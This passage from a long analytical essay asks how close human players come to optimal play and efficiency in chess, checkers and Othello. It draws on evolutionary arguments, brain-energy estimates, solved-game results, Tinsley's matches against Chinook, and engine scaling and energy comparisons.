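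Evolution can also get stuck on a design that no small change would improve. Potochnik gives the example of kangaroos, which could evolve to hop better but would be very unlikely to evolve running on two legs, even if running were superior, because the first steps towards it would make them move worse. Something similar might explain why people struggle to hold many exact chess positions in mind. A slightly more exact memory may have had little value to a hunter-gatherer, even if a much more exact one would make people far better at chess. This is a guess, and one could easily invent a similar explanation for any human weakness.

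### Moravec's prediction

If time under selection matters, brains should be closer to the optimum at old skills than at new ones, as the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988). Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but Moravec thought abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old. Computers of the time could play good checkers but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec took this as a sign that perception and movement are more highly developed in people than reasoning is, and that reasoning seems hard mainly because people are not yet very good at it.

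On this argument, machines should beat people more easily at chess than at table tennis. Results from fast physical games can test this, but the order in which machines overtook people is weak evidence by itself. Engineers might struggle with table tennis because motors are poor or practice is slow, even if human players are far from the best possible. Chess is also only partly a new skill, since players see the board with a very old visual system. Bostrom and Sandberg note that reading similarly relies on much of the machinery for speech. How close people come to optimal chess may depend on how much of the game they can turn into a task the brain already does well.

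### Cannell's estimates

The evolutionary argument would be much stronger if measurements showed that brains were close to a physical limit. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell tried to show this by calculating the minimum energy a brain's wiring and signalling could use.

For the wiring, Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. He argues that each time a bit moves from one tile to the next, it must release an amount of heat related to Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, or about 10<sup>−19</sup> joules for a reliable signal. A human brain has about a billion metres of wiring, which is 10<sup>18</sup> nanometres, and Cannell assumes that it carries 10 bits per second:

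$$10^{18} \times 10 \times 10^{-19} = 1 \text{ watt}$$

The estimate for signalling starts from the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. Cannell counts about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them, each active about once every two seconds, and treats each signal as one to ten simple multiplications, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> multiplications per second. The parts of a synapse are noisy, so it needs many charged particles to give a precise result. Cannell calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, particles and uses about 10<sup>−15</sup> joules. The minimum for all the synapses is therefore 0.1 to 1 watt.

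The two minimums add up to about 1 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a brain of its size. The more common figure of 20 watts would make the gap about twice as large. A smaller brain with shorter wires could use much less energy, but Cannell thinks it would be difficult to cool.

Most of the criticism concerned the wiring. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) argued that the minimum energy needed to move a bit from one place to another is zero. All the digital information on Earth, for example, travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy. Chips use far more because their switches need about 500 millivolts to work reliably, whereas Byrnes estimated that 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a signal along the wire.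 The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose roughly a million times more than the wires require. Byrnes thought that engineers would find this waste very hard to remove, but that no law of physics prevents them from doing so.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a prize contest to check Cannell's essay. One entrant looked for a real cable that broke the proposed limit, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) includes the calculation. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal power loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules), compared with about 10 in Cannell's limit. Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's ideas but became much more sceptical, and now thinks the tile model is probably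 invalid.

These objections seem strong enough to reject the wiring figure as a law of physics. They do not show that a brain could signal using less energy, because a nerve fibre is a thin tube of salty water and a coaxial cable is a thick piece of metal. Cannell's claim was also restricted to ordinary computers. The contest's announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, criticised an earlier reply for relying on exotic machines that avoid erasing information. Brains may still be close to the best that cells can do, but Cannell's wiring calculation does not establish it.

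The calculation for synapses has a different weakness, which is that it takes the number of signals in a real brain as given. It estimates the minimum energy a device would need to produce those signals, so it would not detect the waste if a better-designed brain could do the same thinking with a hundredth of them.

### Efficient hardware can run a poor program

Cannell deals with this problem partly by arguing that brain circuits are well designed for tasks such as vision. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop features similar to those in the first visual area of the cortex, which suggests that both have found good solutions. This is reasonable evidence about vision, though two methods can reach the same solution even if a better one exists. But he says the case that brains are inefficient is quite strong for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

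Nim shows how much learned methods, which Cannell's essay leaves out, can matter in a game. With heaps of three, four and five objects, a player who doesn't know the binary rule can search through many lines of play and still choose badly, while one who knows it removes two objects from the heap of three and wins against any defence. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the rule in 1901. Anyone who learned it could play perfectly with very little thought, even though human brains had not become more efficient.

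These players had brains capable of playing nim perfectly, but they used a worse method until they learned the rule. Evolution had given them the ability to learn it, but someone still had to discover it. We don't know whether chess has undiscovered methods that would help people as much. It probably has no rule as simple as the one for nim, but even a brain that wastes no energy on its signals could spend most of its thinking on the wrong moves.

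### Differences between people

People vary widely in how well they play chess, even though their brains are very similar. If brains were nearly optimal players, we might expect people to play about equally well. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. Yet the beginner and the champion have roughly the same number of neurons and use about the same amount of energy.

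An ordinary brain does not automatically play near its own limit. Much of the difference between ordinary players and champions comes from practice, and a beginner who could become strong after ten years has a brain that can run a much better program than its present one. This is much weaker evidence about champions, who may have found nearly the best program their brains can run or may be thousands of rating points below it.

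Some of the variation probably comes from inherited differences. AI Impacts points out that harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. If some of them affect thinking, people will differ in ability however good the basic design is. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to improve. AI Impacts therefore concludes that we can infer very little from the range of human skill.

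The best performers seem more informative than average ones. One reply to Cannell's essay cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive on about the same energy. Cannell answered that von Neumann was not the only person with such abilities and that the example does not support a difference that large. Even if von Neumann was only a few times more productive than other good mathematicians, most brains must fall short of what the human design allows.

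A more direct challenge to the evolutionary argument is the view that humans are merely the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that we are probably closer to the stupidest species that could do this than to the smartest possible one. Intelligence increased slowly over millions of years, while technology developed within a few thousand years once people could accumulate knowledge. We would therefore expect to be just past the level of intelligence that civilisation requires, since selection has had little time to improve the abilities that technology and board games depend on.

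The threshold view fits the short history of abstract thought, but it is mainly about how capable human brains are, and they could be efficient even if they are weak. Cannell notes that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately, and that human brains are unusual mainly for being several times larger than our energy budget would predict. If so, our ancestors may have crossed the threshold by putting more energy into a design that was already efficient. In that case, the threshold view gives a good reason to expect that larger or differently organised brains could play better, but we can't use it to estimate how much better a player could be on the same 20 watts.

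## Checkers, Othello and chess endgames: people compared with perfect play

In solved games, we can measure how far people fall short of the best possible play by comparing their moves with perfect ones. Complexity theory and evolution don't give us this measurement. The comparison tests only playing strength, not how well people use their limited resources.

### Levels of solution

Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, use three levels of "solved" that the computer scientist Victor Allis defined in 1994. A game is ultra-weakly solved if researchers have proved what result perfect play gives from the starting position, even if they have no strategy that secures it. Hex on large boards is an example, because Nash proved that the first player can win, but his proof doesn't provide a winning strategy. A game is weakly solved if researchers also have a strategy that secures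 the result from the start, and strongly solved if they have one for every position. The strategies must run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise chess would already count as solved, since a program with unlimited time could search every line.

A strong solution is much more useful than a weak one for measuring human mistakes. A weak solution covers only the positions that can arise while one side follows the perfect strategy, and people often leave those positions within a few moves. It also guarantees only the value of the starting position, so if the game is a draw and the opponent blunders, the strategy won't lose but may not win.

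### How computers solved checkers

In the version of checkers popular in North America and Britain, ordinary pieces move diagonally forward, and a player who can capture must do so. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof, which is a weak solution of the game, took 18 years.

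Part of the work ran backwards from the end of the game. In all 120 positions with one piece on the board, the side with that piece has won. The program then solved the 6,972 positions with two pieces. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. The program applied these rules until they settled no more positions, and the rest were draws. It then moved on to three pieces, where every capture leads to a position it had already solved. By 2005, the database held the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

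The other part worked forwards from the start of the game. A managing program kept a tree of possible games and picked the positions most useful for settling the result. Other computers, about 50 of them in the final year, tried to evaluate these positions. They spent about 15 seconds on an ordinary search and, if that proved nothing, 100 seconds on a method designed for proofs. A line of play was complete once only ten pieces were left, because the database then gave the answer. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so lines reached this point quickly.

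The team proved only what it needed to establish the game's result. For example, after one of Black's opening moves, it showed that one of White's seven replies leads to a draw and that none of the other six wins for White. It did not determine whether any of those six loses. The forward search examined roughly 10<sup>14</sup> positions, or one in five million of the total.

The proof confirmed what grandmasters had believed for decades, that checkers is a draw. Its managing program began from a line of play that human experts considered best. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. But Schaeffer and Lake report that an earlier computer analysis of a library of 60,000 opening positions, most of them from the checkers literature, led to hundreds of corrections and overturned some major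 lines. The published analysis was the combined work of many people with unlimited time, so a single player at the board would presumably do worse.

The checkers proof does not provide a simple rule like Bouton's for nim. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik says the result will not help players much until someone turns it into procedures a person can follow.

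### Marion Tinsley

Marion Tinsley is the best candidate for a perfect human player of any serious game. He was an American mathematics professor who dominated checkers from the 1950s until the 1990s. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, among thousands of tournament, match and casual games. Two came in 1992, leaving five before then, although the 2007 paper gives only three for 1950 to 1991. Tinsley finished first in every tournament he entered after 1950, and shared the title only in the last.

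Schaeffer led the team at the University of Alberta that built Chinook, the strongest checkers program of the time. In 1990, Tinsley played a 14-game match against Chinook, winning one game and drawing the rest. In the tenth game, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and its evaluation gave it the advantage. The evaluation fell over the following moves, and Chinook's team eventually resigned. Schaeffer later found that the program would have needed to search about 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

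Tinsley wrote that he had seen to the end of the game one move after the mistake. He can't have done this by searching as Chinook did. Even if each side had only two choices per turn, and the search skipped every line it safely could, looking 60 moves ahead would require examining about a billion positions. Schaeffer attributes the ability to experience. One acquaintance said Tinsley had studied checkers eight hours a day, five days a week, when he was young. After Chinook's first game against him in 1990, Tinsley recited games he had played in the 1940s. Like Jones's Hex programs, he seems to have used a lot of training in place of search.

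This is only one case, and Tinsley's judgement was not always so good. In August 1992, he played Chinook in London for a world title open to people and machines. Chinook ran on a refrigerator-sized computer with eight processors and a database of billions of endgame positions. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. One of his wins was a forfeit, because the program stopped moving in a drawn position.

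Tinsley and Chinook met again in August 1994 and drew the first six games. Tinsley then withdrew because of his health, and Chinook became champion. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died in April 1995. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player, but it had never finished a match against Tinsley that would show whether it was stronger than him.

### Why draws hide mistakes

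Tinsley's few losses do not show that he made few mistakes. A player who makes a losing mistake in a drawn position may still draw if the opponent fails to exploit it. A player who misses a win and draws has also made a mistake without losing.

We cannot tell from Tinsley's losses how often he made losing mistakes. If he made a losing mistake in one game out of 50 and his opponents punished one in ten of these mistakes, he would lose one game in 500, or six in 3,000. He would have the same record if he made a losing mistake in only one game out of 500 and his opponents punished every one. His opponents also made his record look better by playing cautiously. According to Schaeffer, most of them did not even try to win.

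Over the three matches, Chinook beat Tinsley twice in 59 games, or about once in 30. His other five losses came in thousands of games, so his rate of losing to Chinook was more than ten times his rate against everyone else. He was in his mid-sixties, so age might explain some of this, but knowledgeable players told Schaeffer that Tinsley was as strong as ever. More likely, Chinook exploited mistakes that people had missed.

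Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* describes the 1992 match game by game and includes Chinook's evaluations, which provide a partial computer check of Tinsley's moves. In the seventh game, Tinsley rejected a winning move because he believed it only drew. He still believed this after the game, but admitted the error the next morning. The game counts as a draw in his record. In the eighth, he chose a move that seemed to simplify a complicated position, and lost. In the fourteenth, he made a clear mistake in a position where Chinook's search had found a way to draw.

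That makes at least three serious mistakes in 39 games. If he made about 25 moves a game, his rate was around three in a thousand. This is a minimum, because Chinook could not detect every mistake either. Though not perfect, the rate is excellent, especially as the openings were drawn by lot and some were difficult to defend.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over lines of the opponent's discs. The player with more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions. Takizawa (2023) weakly solved the game in *Othello is Solved* and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as human experts had predicted.

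Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 different positions with 50 empty squares and used a strong program, Edax, to estimate their values. He then chose 2,587 of them whose estimated values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To check these estimates, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required examining 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions, and all 2,587 estimates were correct.

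The estimates took much less computation than the proof. At ten seconds for each position, the first round would take a single processor core about a year. At the search speed Takizawa gives, the proof would take a typical core more than a thousand years. A player can therefore judge many positions correctly with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove the answer, and the experts who predicted a draw did something similar.

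However, predicting the value of the starting position is much easier than playing perfectly from it. The experts had only three possible answers to choose from and could draw on decades of games. Othello may be less forgiving than checkers. A draw requires both players to finish with the same number of discs, so a very small mistake can turn a draw into a loss.

### Grandmasters in solved chess endings

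Chess provides the best measurements of human error, because researchers have strongly solved every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. The solutions are called tablebases, and programs build them backwards, like the checkers database. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 424 trillion. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables, which the website put online after a collaboration that began in 2025. The set covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path along a file. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in games.

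With a tablebase, researchers can identify every move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan did this for positions with up to six pieces in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016). They collected 24.6 million moves from an online chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments between the world's strongest players. They left out lost positions because a player cannot make those worse.

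They measured the danger of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders, $\beta$. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, $\beta$ is 0.9, and a player who moved at random would blunder 90% of the time. They then imagined a player who is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance that this player blunders is

$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

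The formula fitted the online games best with $c$ at about 15, and the tournament games with $c$ at about 100. It gives these approximate rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Blunder rate, online players | Blunder rate, top tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The top players are far better than chance but not close to perfect in the most dangerous positions. If their mistakes were independent, they would have a 58% chance of making at least one blunder in ten consecutive decisions at the 90% level. The gap between the two groups reflects thinking time as well as skill, because many of the online games allowed each player only three minutes.

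The danger of the position affected blunders more than the player's strength did. Among online players, a 0.2 increase in $\beta$ raised blunders more than a 600-point drop in rating did, although a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97 points in 100 games. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They gained nothing from this, since they were throwing away certain wins. Perhaps they had learned a generally good rule that fails in those positions, but Anderson and colleagues offer no explanation.

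Players also throw away wins more often when checkmate is further away. Salant and Spenkuch (2021), in *Complexity and Choice*, examined 227 million endgame decisions by experienced players on Lichess, including nearly 350,000 by grandmasters. Across all players, about 3% of choices threw away the win when the player could force checkmate within 15 moves, compared with over 20% when the quickest forced checkmate was more than 60 moves away. Masters made fewer mistakes than the others, but the difference was consistently large only when checkmate was far away.

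Playing only against humans can make a chess ending look easier than it is, just as it made Tinsley's mistakes hard to see. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson solved the ending of king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play*, many grandmasters could not win it against the computer's perfect defence, and one of them, Walter Browne, lost a $100 bet on it.

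Tablebases have also revealed mistakes in famous players' games. Lichess cites a 1976 game in which Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, drew against Viktor Korchnoi from a winning position. In a well-known 1984 ending between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one move could hold the draw at a critical point, and analysts took about thirty years to prove this. These examples are famous or instructive, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

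Not all of these errors are evidence that human brains use their resources badly. A tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer in terabytes of data, which no person could memorise. Programs that rely on learned patterns make mistakes too. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play, and found errors even in endings with three or four pieces. Leela has since improved, but its mistakes suggest that perfect endgame play is difficult for any player that has to generalise from experience.

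### What brings people close to perfect play

A game with many positions can be easy to play perfectly, as nim shows. In an extreme example from Schaeffer and Lake, players take turns filling empty squares on a Go board, and the first to fill 181 of the 361 squares wins. The game has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, but every move is perfect play because the first player always wins.

People come closest to perfect play when most reasonable moves preserve the value of the position. In checkers, a player can often be slightly worse for many moves and still draw. In several games of the 1992 match, Chinook's evaluation strongly favoured one side, but deeper search showed that the game was still drawn. This wide margin for error makes it possible to go years without losing, so a record like Tinsley's is weaker evidence of perfect play than it would be in a game where every small mistake was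 decisive.

People also do better when the consequences of a move appear soon. In one seven-piece chess ending, the winning side needs 1,034 turns, counting both players' moves, to reach a winning capture. No human could calculate that far ahead, and there may be no simple pattern to learn instead.

Study can make up for limited calculation, but only if the same kinds of position recur. Tournament checkers games began from one of 144 short opening sequences, and Tinsley could spend decades learning where each one led. Chess endings are too varied for this. New in Chess' *Revealing mistakes by a strong grandmaster* (2025) observes that a lifetime is too short to learn everything needed to play them perfectly. Colodro (2025), in *Learn how to play (and how not to play) basic rook endgames*, reports that even top grandmasters have misplayed the Lucena position, whose winning method chess books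 teach to beginners.

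## Chess: how much computation and energy human strength requires

Tablebases cover only the endings of chess, so nobody can count all the mistakes in a whole game. We can still ask how much computation and energy a program needs to play as well as a human champion. If the program needs less than a brain uses, champions are not near the optimum for those resources.

### The gap in rating points

Magnus Carlsen was the highest-rated chess player in August 2026, with a FIDE rating of 2823, according to ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026). CCRL, a group of volunteers who rate engines by playing them against each other, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. Under the Elo formula, with a gap of 827 points, Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

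That calculation treats two separate rating scales as one. FIDE's ratings come from games between people, and CCRL's come from games between engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that an 1800 rating from one community is not the same as one from another. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a program that learned chess through self-play, noted that people and computers had played too few official games against each other to link the two scales accurately.

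An engine's rating also differs between lists. At the end of 2017, the organisers of TCEC, a computer championship, rated Stockfish at 3226, while its CCRL rating was above 3400. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the pieces at the start.

Chess engines are now clearly stronger than the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossover to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The Swedish testers had calibrated their scale with games against people in 2000. In 2014, Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, scored only half a point in two games against Stockfish despite having an extra pawn.

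### The rating of perfect play

If perfect play had a rating, we could say how far below it people are. The computer scientist Ken Regan has tried to estimate that rating from the quality of players' moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth used strong engines to judge each move instead of using game results. Engines measure a player's advantage in pawns. If the best move leaves a player 0.48 pawns ahead and the player chooses one that leaves them 0.27 behind, the error is 0.75 pawns.

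In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan averaged these errors for players at 36 rating levels and fitted a straight line through the results. The rating at which the line reaches zero error is the estimate for perfect play. For example, if players rated 2000 lost 0.12 pawns per move on average and players rated 2600 lost 0.06, each reduction of 0.01 would correspond to 100 rating points, and the estimate would be 3200.

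Estimates of the rating of perfect play from real games vary widely with the measure used. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan reports 3193 from a straight line fitted to games played in late 2024, which is lower than the ratings engines already have. A curve fitted to games from January 2025 gives about 3500. Defining perfection as always choosing the engine's top-ranked move gives an estimate above 5000, but major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time. The engine analysis behind all these figures is only about 3100 to 3200 in strength, so Regan warns that any estimate above 3100 needs other support.

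He therefore relies more on an argument about scores. Regan thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, with a little randomness added to its choices, could score at least 25% against any opponent. The randomness prevents an opponent from working out exactly how Stockfish will reply and steering it towards a mistake. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 75% is ahead by

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 191 \text{ points}$$

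No player could then have a rating above the 3800s, and Regan gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), he had assumed that the best engines could score 10 to 15% against any opponent. Given the TCEC rating of 3226, that assumption puts the highest possible rating between about 3530 and 3610. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed score, and nobody has a perfect opponent to test it against.

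Peter Gerdes, a commenter on the 2017 post, objected that perfect play need not earn the highest possible rating. If chess is a draw, a perfect player could choose harmless moves and let much weaker opponents draw, while a player who set difficult problems would win more often. Regan's argument avoids this objection because it limits the rating of every possible player, perfect or not. Gerdes also doubted that an engine could compete with an opponent with unlimited resources, which is harder to answer.

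Another approach estimates the rating of perfect play from how often games are drawn. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that the frequency of draws in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, depends on the players' strength. If two perfect players always draw, we can extend this trend to the rating at which every game is a draw. In *Perfect play*, a forum discussion, Laskos compared one such estimate of about 4400 with his own estimate of 4450, which he got by adding up the shrinking gains from extra computation. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling near 4000 for a similar reason, but much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT and it offers no new measurements.

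Draw rates depend heavily on the starting position. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, the forum member Jouni reported 100-game matches between two recent versions of Stockfish from the normal starting position. They drew 98% of the games at a fast pace and all of them with twice as much time. This doesn't show that either version plays perfectly, because similar programs may miss the same winning chances. Engine testers usually start from unbalanced openings to get more decisive games, and have each program play both sides. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, but the gain might almost disappear if every game started from the normal position.

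If the ceiling is within Regan's range, Carlsen is roughly 700 to 1,200 points below it. He would score about 2% against a player 700 points stronger and 0.1% against one 1,200 points stronger. Human and engine ratings are on different scales, which adds an error of unknown size.

### Champion strength on old computers

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move.

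Hippke asked how much of this hardware a better program would have needed in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that evaluates positions with rules written by hand. He limited how many positions it could examine, then ran 10,000 matches between it, slower versions of it, and older engines. He used old speed tests to work out which computers could examine that many positions in the time available.

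At full speed on 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. When it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2850, roughly Kasparov's level. The 486DX4, a desktop chip sold in 1994, ran 70 million instructions per second. By this estimate, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write a program as good as Stockfish 8.

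Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021 and published the results in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He began with about 17.5 million positions per move and halved the number twelve times. These are some of the results:

| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

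Rating rises roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation adds points instead of doubling the rating. The graph in Hippke's first post shows this logarithmic relationship, although the text says at one point that rating grows with the square of computation. The gain per doubling also shrinks as the program gets stronger. In the 2021 experiment, the first doubling added 335 points and the last added 14. *time odds matches* reports the same pattern for newer engines. Doubling the time for each move added 15 to 37 points for Stockfish 14 and 34 to 55 for Komodo Dragon.

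Near the top of the scale, a program needs much more computation for a small gain in strength, but Kasparov's level is well below that region. Stockfish 8 reached his level by examining around 80,000 positions per move, over 400,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. Most of the difference must come from choosing better which positions to examine and evaluating them more accurately.

The programs improved this much in small steps over many years. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in fast games. An estimate based on Stockfish 3 of the computation required for a given strength would therefore have been too high by at least that factor. The current figure is also only an upper limit on the computation required.

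The experiment has weaknesses. Hippke kept memory constant, although old computers had much less. He reports that the memory Stockfish uses to store its search results is worth only a few points, but a very old machine might not have been able to run the program. He also had to recompile Stockfish for the oldest chips.

The date is less certain than the number of positions. Hippke's 2021 post changes the computer that matches Kasparov's level from a 1994 machine to a 1997 one, but it seems to allow the old machines only about a second for each move. The post lists a 386 chip from 1989 at 1,000 positions per second. In three minutes, that chip would examine 180,000 positions, which corresponds to a rating of about 3000 in the table. This suggests that 1997 is a cautious estimate, though it doesn't prove that a 1989 desktop could have beaten Kasparov, since the ratings come from engine lists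 and a human champion also plays better with more time.

Matches between versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 were 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests, but 379 apart on a rating list that includes many different engines. Since Hippke's 2021 ladder consists of matches between faster and slower copies of Stockfish 8, the slower copies may be stronger than the table shows.

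In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on an HTC mobile phone, played human opponents in the Copa Mercosur tournament in Buenos Aires. It won nine games and drew one, for a performance rating of 2898, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Ten games against players well below world-championship level cannot establish a rating precisely, but because these opponents had human ratings, the result supports Hippke's conclusion without depending on engine lists.

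### Energy per game

In *Energy efficiency in motion and thought*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Hasegawa (2018) wrote that a human brain playing Go or chess uses five to six orders of magnitude less energy than a supercomputer. The letter gives no calculation, only a reference to a paper on molecular biology. If the brain uses 20 watts, the claim implies that the supercomputer uses 2 to 20 megawatts. Some supercomputers use that much, but the machines that beat the champions were not among them.

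Deep Blue had 510 processors and chess chips, which would have had to average nearly 4,000 watts each for the machine to use even 2 megawatts. If each processor and its equipment used 500 watts and each chess chip used 10, the machine would have used about 20 kilowatts, or a thousand times as much as a brain. If each of AlphaGo's 1,920 processors used 100 watts and each of its 280 graphics processors used 300, it would have used about 276 kilowatts, or 14,000 times as much as a brain. Hasegawa's figure therefore looks too high by a factor of at least 7 for AlphaGo and 100 for Deep Blue.

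The comparison reverses for later chess programs. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and each player has three minutes per move. Counting only the time on the player's own clock, a 20-watt brain uses

$$20 \times 180 \times 40 = 144{,}000 \text{ joules}$$

We can use an Intel i7-4770K as the computer's chip, since CCRL adjusts its tests to it. Hippke gives its speed as 9.2 million positions per second. Intel rates the chip at 84 watts, so 150 watts is a reasonable allowance for the whole computer. The computer needs about 0.015 seconds and 2.2 joules per move to examine 137,000 positions, or about 90 joules over 40 moves.

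| Player | Approximate rating | Assumed power | Energy for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human champion | 2823 (FIDE) | 20 watts | 144,000 joules |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Near Kasparov's level | 20,000 watts | 144 million joules |
| Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone, 2009 | 2898 (ten games against people) | 2.5 watts | 18,000 joules |
| Stockfish 8, 137,000 positions per move | 2977 (engine scale) | 150 watts | 90 joules |
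| Stockfish 8, 17.5 million positions per move | 3302 (engine scale) | 150 watts | 11,400 joules |

The phone figure assumes that a game used one full charge of a typical phone battery of that time. The two Stockfish rows assume that the computer stops drawing power as soon as it has chosen a move. A real desktop keeps drawing power, but it could use the spare time to play other games, so this is a fair way to measure the energy each decision needs.

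At about the level of a human champion, Stockfish used roughly 1,600 times less energy than a brain. If the engine scale overstates strength by 300 points, the version in the last row should still be as strong as any person, and it used about 13 times less energy than a brain. People are therefore not at the optimum for energy and time during a game of chess.

Only part of the brain's energy goes into chess, since the brain also controls breathing, keeps the player upright and processes sounds. Concentrating on a task raises its energy use by less than 5%, or 1 watt. If we count only this extra watt, the human total falls to 7,200 joules, which is less than Stockfish needed at full strength but 80 times the 90 joules it needed at champion level. The brain would match that lower figure only if chess used less than a thousandth of its power.

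However, this result concerns the optimum in the broader sense, which allows any device with the same resources. A brain cannot run Stockfish because its neurons are far too slow to examine 137,000 positions in three minutes, and chess champions may still be close to the best that such slow neurons can do.

Ten thousand hours of practice at 20 watts use 720 million joules. If a champion plays 1,000 serious games in a career, practice adds 720,000 joules per game, five times the energy used in the game itself.

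Stockfish's development used far more energy. By November 2026, volunteers had provided over 20,900 years of processor time to test changes to the program. At 20 watts per processor core, this comes to about 13 trillion joules, as much as 18,000 champions would use in practice. This total excludes the energy used for Leela Chess Zero, whose network Stockfish's developers used to evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions.

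This energy can be divided among all the games that copies of Stockfish play. After 18 million games, each game's share would be 720,000 joules, the same as the champion's. So Stockfish is more efficient than the brain when as widely used as it is, but it would be less efficient if we built it to play only one career's worth of games.

### Strong moves without search

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. Later psychologists estimated from such records that even the best players seldom consider more than about a hundred positions. The chess program Stockfish 8 examines 10 to 100 million positions per second on an ordinary computer, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020).

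People play much better than Stockfish 8 relative to the number of positions they examine. With 4,300 positions per move, Hippke's version had a rating of only 1903, and it would presumably be far weaker with a hundred positions. This used to be a good argument that human chess players had found something programs lacked. They recognise patterns that help them see which moves are worth considering, so they need to search less.

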